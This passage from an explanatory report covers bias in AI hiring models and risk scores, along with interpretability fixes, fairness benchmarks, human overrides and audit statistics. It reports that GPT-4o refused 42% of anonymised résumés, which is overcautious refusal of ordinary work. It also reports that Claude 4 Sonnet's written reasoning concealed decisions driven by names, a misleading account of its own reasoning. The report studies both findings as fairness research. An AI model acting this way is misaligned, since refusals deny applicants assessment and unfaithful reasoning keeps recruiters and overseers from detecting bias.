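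Mistakes in a test's design can also create an apparent gap between groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, a change in the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' results by 0.32 points, but the Black names were on different applications from the white ones. When the researchers compared results on comparable applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

### Realistic details bring bias back

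Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias still work when the prompt looks more like real hiring. They used real résumés from the IT sector, changed the names, and included one of four anti-bias instructions in each prompt. When the prompt lacked realistic hiring details, the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

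They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, a smaller open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

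The cause is unclear. Meta's page mentions "people from all backgrounds", but removing such phrases barely changed the result. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering. It returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. A recruiter who read that reasoning would see only ordinary comments about skills and experience, and might follow the biased advice.

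Newer studies support parts of this. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to ignore each candidate's name and gender completely, and the preference for women hardly changed. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reused 20 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's data and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reliable gap in newer models, but they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had found little bias with such prompts too. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full realistic test on the newest commercial models. The 12-point figure is a good reason to test with realistic prompts, but not an estimate of how biased today's models are.

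### Removing names and editing the model

Removing names works better than telling a model to ignore them. In the Japanese study, it eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. An employer that didn't check for refusals could lose many applicants without noticing.

A résumé without a name can still reveal a person's ethnicity or gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on such résumés, and the models could infer ethnicity mainly from the languages listed and gender mainly from hobbies and other activities. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants who mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those who mentioned Georgetown or Emory. An employer could also delete colleges, but that would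 remove information that may matter for the job.

Karvonen and Marks's alternative is to edit the model's internal representations. As a model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers. The researchers gave each model prompts about people of different races, averaged the numbers for each group, and used the difference between the averages to find a "direction" that tracks race. They did the same for gender. Whenever the model later reads an application, the method changes each list v to

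v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length one, v · u is how far the list v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white applicants average 3 along u and Black applicants average −1, the midpoint is 1. An applicant at 2.6 and another at −0.4 would both move to 1, and the part of each list perpendicular to u would stay the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, although the researchers had found the directions without using college names. This suggests the models represent race in a similar way whether the cue is a name or a college. On a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, two of the four edited models lost less than half a percentage point, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

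This is better evidence for editing than for instructions, but it covers only four open models, two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can't edit its internals and would have to persuade the developer to. The edit also has to fit the model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race is spread across many internal units, and concluded that developers need to locate it separately in each model.

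A model can use race in its decisions even when no obvious "race" feature is found inside it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) changed a model's credit decisions by altering the racial information inside it, but found no feature corresponding to race when it used a common technique for breaking a model's activity into separate features.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

One of the 70 decisions in Tamkin and colleagues' test is whether to go on a date with someone. An answer that depends on the person's age or gender counts as discrimination, which is an odd standard for dating. A paired test treats every difference between groups as a fault, so it can't be the only test for a system that will handle cases like the hijab and the baseball cap.

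Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure difference awareness. Four cover questions of fact, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum in the US, and four cover questions that depend on values, such as which of two assumptions would be more harmful. Each benchmark has 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer picks out one group, and in the other half the groups should get the same treatment. The table shows how to count a model's answers on one benchmark.

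| | Picks group 1 | Picks group 2 | Treats them the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is the right answer | A | B | C |
| Equal treatment is the right answer | D | E | F |

Each row adds up to 1,000, and A and F count the correct answers. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware falls when the model also treats groups differently where it shouldn't. If A is 600, D is 150 and E is 50, DiffAware is 600 / 1,000, or 0.60, and CtxtAware is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that found every real difference but picked a group in every equal-treatment question would score 1 on DiffAware and only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

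Neither score distinguishes B from C. In the example, 400 answers in the top row are wrong. It would be bad if the model treated a hijab like a baseball cap in all 400, and worse if it protected the cap and banned the hijab. Wang and colleagues mention another measure, (A − B) / (A + B + C), that does distinguish them. It equals 0.60 if all the errors are of the first kind and 0.20 if all are of the second.

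The researchers tested ten models. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models had better CtxtAware scores but not better DiffAware scores.

Debiasing prompts mostly made DiffAware worse, especially on the value-based questions. One of the four prompts, from Tamkin and colleagues, was a version of the instruction to ignore protected characteristics, which had worked so well on Claude 2.0. With such prompts, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might say instead that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because models asked to be fair were less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware on the value-based questions, but generally lowered CtxtAware.

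### Asking first whether the group matters

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tested a two-step method in which the model must state whether group membership is relevant to the question before answering it. The paper compared this method with asking directly, asking the model to remove bias from its first answer, defining the two principles of fairness, and showing the model solved examples. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four value-based benchmarks.

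The researchers looked for signs of a default to equal treatment inside seven open models. They gave each model the same question with either the right or the wrong first-step answer already filled in, and noted which internal units responded most to the change. They then switched off (ablated) the 100 units in each layer most closely tied to the right answer.

Switching off these units lowered correct answers by an average of 14.2 percentage points on questions where groups should be treated differently and 20.4 points on questions that called for equal treatment. Switching off the same number of random units lowered them by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively. The units linked to equal treatment were also fewer and more closely coordinated, and on questions asked directly, they were the more active set in most cases for six of the seven models.

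This shows that the units affect the answers, but it is weaker evidence that models use equal treatment as a shortcut. The researchers found the units by changing a label in the prompt, so switching the units off may only have stopped the models from using the label.

The researchers also found two problems with the method. First, the models' answers in the initial step were often badly lopsided. Half the questions on each benchmark call for different treatment, but on the affirmative action questions, eight of the ten models said more than 96% of the time that group membership mattered. So the models may have replaced one shortcut with another. Second, better initial answers didn't always lead to better final ones. On two benchmarks, the models did about as well when given the wrong initial answer as when given the correct one, and one model sometimes did better with the wrong one.

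The two-step method's drawback appears in the CtxtAware results, in the paper's appendix. Among the five methods, its average rank was 2.2 on harmful assumptions, 3.5 on offensive phrases, 4.0 on affirmative action and 4.3 on cultural appropriation.

| | Asked directly | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAware | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| CtxtAware | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Correct when equal treatment was right | about 440 of 1,000 | about 140 of 1,000 |

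The model found more of the real differences but treated groups differently in most of the cases where it shouldn't have. In a hiring system, that could be unlawful disparate treatment. The method did better elsewhere and raised the same model's overall accuracy on harmful assumptions from 57% to 69%. But the 28 wins alone aren't enough reason for an employer to adopt it.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

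People can dispute which answers to the value-based questions are correct. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black Americans working as management analysts, the number of white Americans, or neither. The benchmark counts "Black Americans" as correct because they are underrepresented in a well-paid job. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose neither and be marked wrong, even if they fully understood the facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share, and generally not to average the scores.

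A model could also answer most of these questions correctly by choosing the minority group whenever the job is well paid, even if it had no information about representation. The questions that call for extra effort all concern jobs that pay more than 1.25 times the median wage, and the equal-treatment questions concern jobs that pay less than 0.85 times the median.

The legal questions are more useful to an employer because they have firmer answers. But they cover US law as of the end of 2024, and they come from only 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times. At least four of the eight benchmarks depend on American facts or law, and the rest probably reflect Western values. All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas a hiring assistant might write a paragraph about an applicant. No one has shown that a model with higher scores makes fairer decisions about real people, so the scores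 are best used to compare models and find weaknesses worth investigating.

### A test plan for a hiring or benefits assistant

An employer could test a hiring assistant as follows. A benefits office could use the same plan with claims in place of résumés.

1. Test the whole assistant as it will run, with the real instructions, job description, company text and type of answer. If it produces both a score and a salary, test both. Repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change.

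2. Collect several hundred realistic applications and submit each one under names from every group, using many names per group. Compare combinations such as Black women and white men, as well as each characteristic separately. If the assistant ranks applicants, vary their order and mix in others of different quality. Submit some applications twice without changes to see how often the answer changes anyway.

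3. Decide in advance how large a gap would stop the launch, and use enough pairs to detect it. If a change of name alters about 6% of decisions, as it did for GPT-3.5, 500 independent pairs give a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, and 2,200 pairs give about one. Reusing the same résumés with new names adds less information than using new résumés. It's also worth adding a known bias to a copy of the results, to check that the analysis finds it.

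4. Change other details one at a time, including age, college, languages, hobbies and any mention of a disability. Add a career gap to some résumés, with and without a reason. This would reveal the treatment Dana received, which a change of name would miss.

5. Remove names and anything else the assistant doesn't need, then run the tests again and count refusals. Keep an anti-bias instruction only if it helps in the full, realistic setting. If gaps remain and the employer can access the model's internals, it can try editing them.

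6. With a lawyer or benefits specialist, write cases in which a difference between people should change the answer, and pair each with a similar case in which it shouldn't. An employer might ask about a hijab and a baseball cap under the same dress code. A benefits office might pair a payment that depends on age with one that doesn't. Calculate DiffAware and CtxtAware separately, and read every answer that favours the wrong group. Where the law gives a definite answer, write it into the software as a fixed rule so that the decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

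## Fitting the system to the people who use it

Most of the tests and corrections described so far apply to a score, but a loan officer, judge or recruiter usually makes the final decision and can follow the score or override it. If staff override a fair score more readily for one group, their decisions will be unfair. Overrides can also make decisions fairer when the score is biased, if staff make them in the cases the score gets wrong.

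### How equal scores become unequal decisions

Suppose 500 majority and 500 minority applicants come to Dana's lender, and both groups have the same mix of risks. A fair score flags 100 applicants from each group. A biased score, which adds points for the northern postcode, flags the same 100 majority applicants but 150 minority ones. Loan officers review every flagged application and can still grant the loan.

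| Score, and what the officers do | Majority refused | Minority refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fair score; officers follow every flag | 100 | 100 |
| Fair score; officers override 50 majority flags and 20 minority flags | 50 | 80 |
| Biased score; officers follow every flag | 100 | 150 |
| Biased score; officers override the 50 flags that the postcode caused | 100 | 100 |

A group's refusal rate is

refusal rate = flag rate × (1 − override rate)

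The fair score flags 20% of each group. If officers override half of the flags in the majority group and a fifth of those in the minority group, the refusal rates are 10% for the majority and 16% for the minority, a gap that an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss.

Automation bias, or deferring to software despite evidence of a mistake, does the most damage when the score is biased. Selective override means overriding the same recommendation more often for one group than for another. It can make decisions unfair even when the score is fair, but it isn't always wrong. In the bottom row of the table, the officers override flags only for minority applicants, which makes the decisions equal. Whether discretion helps therefore depends on which flags people override.

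### Judges with risk scores

Kentucky shows unusually clearly what a recommendation does, because judges there had the risk score before they had the recommendation. They set bail over the phone in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case and, often, the defendant's risk level. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail, with no recommendation for people at high risk.

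Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the high-risk defendants as a comparison group in about 131,000 cases. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, while the rate for high-risk defendants barely changed. Part of the rise may have come from another clause of the law, which required judges to consider risk levels they had been free to ignore. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the high-risk line.

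The recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. Albright argues that it changed their decisions because a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if the defendant commits another crime. In support of this, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious.

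The cut-off Kentucky chose also mattered. The state's score ran from 0 to 24, and it recommended release without money bail for defendants who scored below 14. That covered 90% of defendants, while judges had been releasing 32% without money bail. A cut-off of 4 on the same score would have matched what judges were already doing.

Judges still demanded money bail, or refused release, in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. To override the advice, they only had to say a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk". Albright found that, even among defendants at the same level of risk, judges overrode lenient advice more often for Black defendants. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier analysis by Albright in which the resulting bail decisions were more racially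 unequal than both the recommendations and judges' earlier decisions.

Virginia used its score in sentencing for serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but deviated from it in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than predicting crime. The state saw no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the study reports that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. An abstract of a talk on the research, in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), mentions racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it.

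In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the same two researchers found little or no effect on incarceration in either state. This need not contradict Albright, who studied the kind of bail judges set, not the number of people in jail. The brief also reports that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, so a defendant's treatment still depended heavily on who heard the case.

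Those studies all compare periods or groups. Imai and colleagues instead ran a randomised trial, in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score for pretrial risk, in some cases and not in others. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. It may have widened the gap between the sexes, making the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often. However, the trial covered only one judge, and the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia shows how much judges differ.

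If judges mostly follow their own judgment, the quality of their overrides matters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides by bail judges in a US city, using a method designed to handle selective labels. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Abolishing overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse.

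*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It is therefore risky to predict a tool's effect on racial gaps from its scores alone.

### Who narrowed the gap in Allegheny County

Child protection call screeners make a similar decision under similar pressure. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, they decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Two careful studies seem to disagree about what reduced the racial gap. Cheng and colleagues credit the workers, while *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) credits the tool.

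The figures that Cheng and colleagues calculated explain most of the disagreement. They cover only reports on which staff had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool acting alone, and found that the gap was less than half as large with the workers. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers before and after they got the tool. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Replacing the workers with the tool would therefore probably have widened the gap, while giving them the tool probably narrowed it a little.

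The comparison with the tool alone is hypothetical, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, because the county never meant to automate the decision. It also depends on the threshold. Cheng and colleagues assumed that any score of 15 or more would trigger an investigation, which produces nearly the largest gap of any threshold from 10 to 20, though workers did better than the tool at all of them. The comparison also used an early version of the tool, and the workers were partly correcting for its poor label. That version showed staff the higher of two scores, one predicting that the child would be removed from home and the other that somebody would report the family again. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something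 other than serious abuse.

The before-and-after comparison has its own problems, since other things may have changed in the same years and the overall gap began to widen again after its initial drop. The studies also differ on how the gap narrowed. In the table above, investigations became more common for both groups, but the increase was larger for white children. In the longer records that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, which count reports rather than children, the investigation rate hardly changed for white families and fell by about four points for Black families. This difference matters to families facing investigation. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied the same county and found no change in the disparities from the period before the tool, though the disparities were smaller than the tool alone would have produced. Vaithianathan also led the tool's development,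 which is a reason for someone else to replicate the favourable result.

### Trials in child protection

Randomised trials keep other changes over time from distorting the results. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills ran one in a Colorado county over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score predicting the child's chance of going into foster care.

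Children whose teams had the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. A broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, also fell, and that result was significant. The software failed to show the score for about one in nine of the children who should have had one. These children fared no better than the group without scores, which suggests that the score itself made the difference.

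The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring families more often. They seem to have used the score as a quick summary of a family's history, which freed them to discuss what had changed. Their notes mentioned family structure and recent changes in circumstances more often when they had the score. The gains came mostly from complicated reports.

The results on race are encouraging but weak. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child. The difference largely disappeared with the score, but only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The estimated reductions in health gaps between groups were also large, at 50% to 80%, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

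A newer trial also suggests that risk scores reduce harm, but it found a different pattern of decisions. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score provided foster care or services to more of the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

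### Recruiters with a biased assistant

In courts, the common problem is that people ignore the software, but a hiring experiment found that people followed the AI's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants chose without AI help, and others got recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

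University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preference, whichever group it favoured. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The same article cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they never reject an applicant without human review. If real recruiters behave like these participants, that review would remove very little bias.

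People probably defer to AI less when candidates clearly differ than they did in the experiment, where the candidates were equally good. Following the assistant never meant choosing a weaker candidate, so no single recommendation looked like a mistake. The bias showed only in the overall pattern, which a person choosing a handful of candidates can hardly see. An employer can see it by adding up hundreds of choices, so checking for this kind of bias is the employer's job rather than each recruiter's.

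### Designing the review

Agencies can easily control when staff see the score. In Allegheny County, a caseworker gathers the facts, assesses the risk and makes a recommendation before running the tool. In Colorado, the team heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score. The idea is that people who have already formed a view are less likely to defer to the score. Neither study compared this order with the reverse, so the good results in these places support it only indirectly. Whether or not this order helps, recording the first judgement lets a manager see how often the score changed someone's mind, in which direction and for whom.

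Hiding names and other identity details from reviewers should make selective override harder, since an officer can't treat groups differently without knowing who belongs to them. California applies this idea to prosecutors by redacting police reports, as described earlier. The test of the redaction software showed that race was hard to guess, but not that charging decisions became fairer. In hiring, hiding names from the recruiter doesn't correct a biased AI assistant that has already processed them, so the employer has to remove them before the application reaches the software. An agency can hide very little from social workers who will visit a family's home.

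Asking people to justify overrides works better when doing so takes some effort. Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation with a couple of words, and constantly did. In Allegheny County, the highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and a supervisor who wants to stop it has to document the reasons for others to review. Under the first version of the tool, supervisors overrode the default for 21% of these children. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap shrank most among the highest-risk reports, by 6 points or 65%, and that this reduction lasted. The default seems to have limited how far individual screeners could apply their own standards.

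If the lender's officers needed written approval to override a flag, a bad score would also be harder to correct, and Dana would have less chance of being approved despite the six points for her postcode. A builder should make overrides harder only after checking the label and the score for each group. Even then, it makes sense to require more justification for harsh overrides, such as refusing an applicant whom the score would approve, than for lenient ones.

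Overrides are most useful when the reviewer knows something that the model doesn't. The Colorado model used only the family's past, not the current allegation, and the workers knew this, so it was obvious what they could add. In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, which accidentally tested whether staff notice mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the score in those cases, although nothing on the screen showed that it was wrong. The workers presumably saw that it didn't fit the rest of the file.

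A loan officer who sees only Dana's score of 34 can't tell that five of the points came from a career gap. The screen could show this, along with the fact that the model had no information about the reason for the gap and Dana's note on her form that she was at home with a small child. The officer could then correct that part of the score. The lender should still decide in advance which reasons count, or officers will accept an explanation from one applicant and reject the same one from another.

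Training in Colorado used examples of when not to follow the score. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and the score is low. Workers should not investigate a new report that doesn't describe abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly recalled that the score summarised history and didn't measure every kind of future risk. The trial didn't separate the effect of training from the effects of the score and of group discussion of each case. Larger teams improved equity more when they had the score, but the trial didn't assign workers to teams at random.

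Monitoring overrides by group is the most direct way to detect selective override. Among people with similar scores and the same recommendation, the lender would compare how often officers overrode it for each group. It should count lenient and harsh overrides separately, because they can cancel out. In the example at the start of this section, officers overrode 50% of majority flags and 20% of minority flags. With 100 flags in each group, the margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 12 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For a single officer with 20 flags from each group, the margin on the same difference is about 28 points, so the lender should wait for more cases before concluding anything.

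A difference in rates doesn't show which group the officers are judging wrongly, but repayment data can help identify it. Suppose 40% of flagged applicants in each group would default. If 20 of the 50 majority applicants approved on override default, the officers have chosen no better than chance. If only two of the 20 minority applicants default, the officers have probably been demanding stronger evidence from them. The lender could then share these results with the officers, though such feedback is less common than one might expect. In Allegheny County, call screeners never learned what became of the families they had assessed, so they had little opportunity to improve.

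### When reviewers are least likely to help

Human review matters most when the software recommends something harsh, which is also when disagreeing is most dangerous for the reviewer. Albright recounts that a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal partly because a man who went on to kill had been released on low bail that did not match his risk assessment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

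Dana's loan officer has the same incentive on a smaller scale. If the officer overrides the flag and Dana defaults, the loss appears in the records next to the officer's name, but a wrongful refusal leaves no such record. A lender that wants officers to correct its score has to judge their overrides together, by how well the approved applicants repay as a group, instead of punishing officers for each loan that goes bad.

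## Auditing before and after launch

A company can choose a sound label, correct its model and train its staff, and still reject one group more often than another without noticing. To check for this, an auditor chooses a decision to examine, identifies each applicant's group, compares the groups' selection rates and tests whether chance could explain any difference. If chance is an unlikely explanation, the auditor looks within smaller groups and searches for a cause. Somebody has to repeat the audit after launch because the applicants, staff and software keep changing.

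### Choosing the decision and the unit

Suppose an employer fills one job in two steps. Software screens the applications, and recruiters then choose whom to interview from those that pass.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 | |
| Passed the software | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) | 0.94 |
| Got an interview, of those who passed | 120 (75%) | 90 (60%) | 0.80 |
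| Got an interview, of all who applied | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |

An auditor who examined only the software would see rates of 80% and 75%, which look close. The recruiters' choices add a larger gap. The audit should therefore start with the final decision and then go through each step that led to it.

Before launch, there are no real decisions to examine. The employer can run the software on last year's applications, or alongside the old process without showing anyone the results, but this tests only the software. Testing how recruiters use its results requires a trial or data from after launch.

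The auditor also has to choose the unit, the set of people whose rates will be compared. In hiring, the natural unit is everyone who applies for one job at one employer over a stated period, because applicants for an accounting job compete only with each other.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the Black applicants' ratio here is 45 / 60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The ratio alone doesn't determine whether there was unlawful discrimination, whichever side of 0.8 it falls on. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*.

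The ratio can mislead because it depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. In the previous section's example, loan officers who overrode a fair score unevenly refused 10% of majority applicants and 16% of minority applicants. The approval rates were 90% and 84%, a ratio of 0.93, which easily passes the rule, yet minority applicants were 1.6 times as likely to be refused. When an employer hires 3% of applicants from one group and 2% from another, the ratio fails the rule over a difference of one applicant in a hundred. An auditor should always report the rates next to the ratio.

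The rule is also losing its official standing. In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the Justice Department's June opinion. The EEOC also plans to rescind them and has sent its plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rule's arithmetic will remain useful to employers because several states still enforce disparate impact law.

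### Testing for chance

An employer that interviews all four of its white applicants and three of its four Black applicants also has an impact ratio of 0.75, but nobody could conclude much from one person. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator measures how much the two rates would typically differ by luck if both groups had the same prospects. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because luck alone would produce a gap this large in either direction only about one time in 20.

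With 200 people in each group and rates of 60% and 45%, p is 52.5% and z is 0.15 / 0.050, or about 3.0. A gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. With the same rates but only 30 people in each group, z is 0.15 / 0.129, or about 1.2, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The second result doesn't clear the employer. With groups of 30, the gap would have to reach about 25 points before the test detected it, so the auditor should report that the sample was too small and collect more data. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 20,000 people in each group, a gap of a single point can be statistically significant, which is a good reason to look at the size of the gap as well as z.

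### Testing many jobs at once

A company that tests 100 jobs in which both groups have identical prospects should still expect about five significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows for this. For each job, the auditor converts z into a p-value, the probability that luck would produce a gap at least that large. The auditor then sorts the jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives the job in place k, out of m jobs, a limit of

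(k / m) × 0.05

The auditor finds the last job on the list whose p-value is within its limit, then counts that job and every job above it as findings. Suppose the auditor tests ten jobs and five have p-values below 0.05.

| Place in the list | p-value | Limit | Counts as a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
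| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |

The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the findings to about 5%, but it also discards some real disparities.

Pooling all the jobs into one test would avoid the problem, but it can hide a disparity completely. Here is an invented company with two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
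| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 1.33 |
| Finance job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 |

The combined hiring rates look equal, although the company favours Black applicants for the warehouse and white applicants for finance. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the warehouse hires 60% of applicants from each group and finance hires 20%. If most white applicants choose the warehouse and most Black applicants choose finance, white applicants will have a higher combined hiring rate even though each job treats the groups alike.

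### The pymetrics study

The warehouse and finance illustration comes from Sarah Bana, an economist quoted in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). She was explaining the findings of *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the findings.

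Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and the rest were unlikely to reach a human recruiter. The company aimed to debias every model. Outside researchers it funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process for those models included a constraint against adverse impact.

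Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company had found the same in earlier research. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Recommended overall | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for many tests |
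|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The often-quoted 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The positions in that 10.6% received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figures were 14.7% of applications and 18.5% of people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

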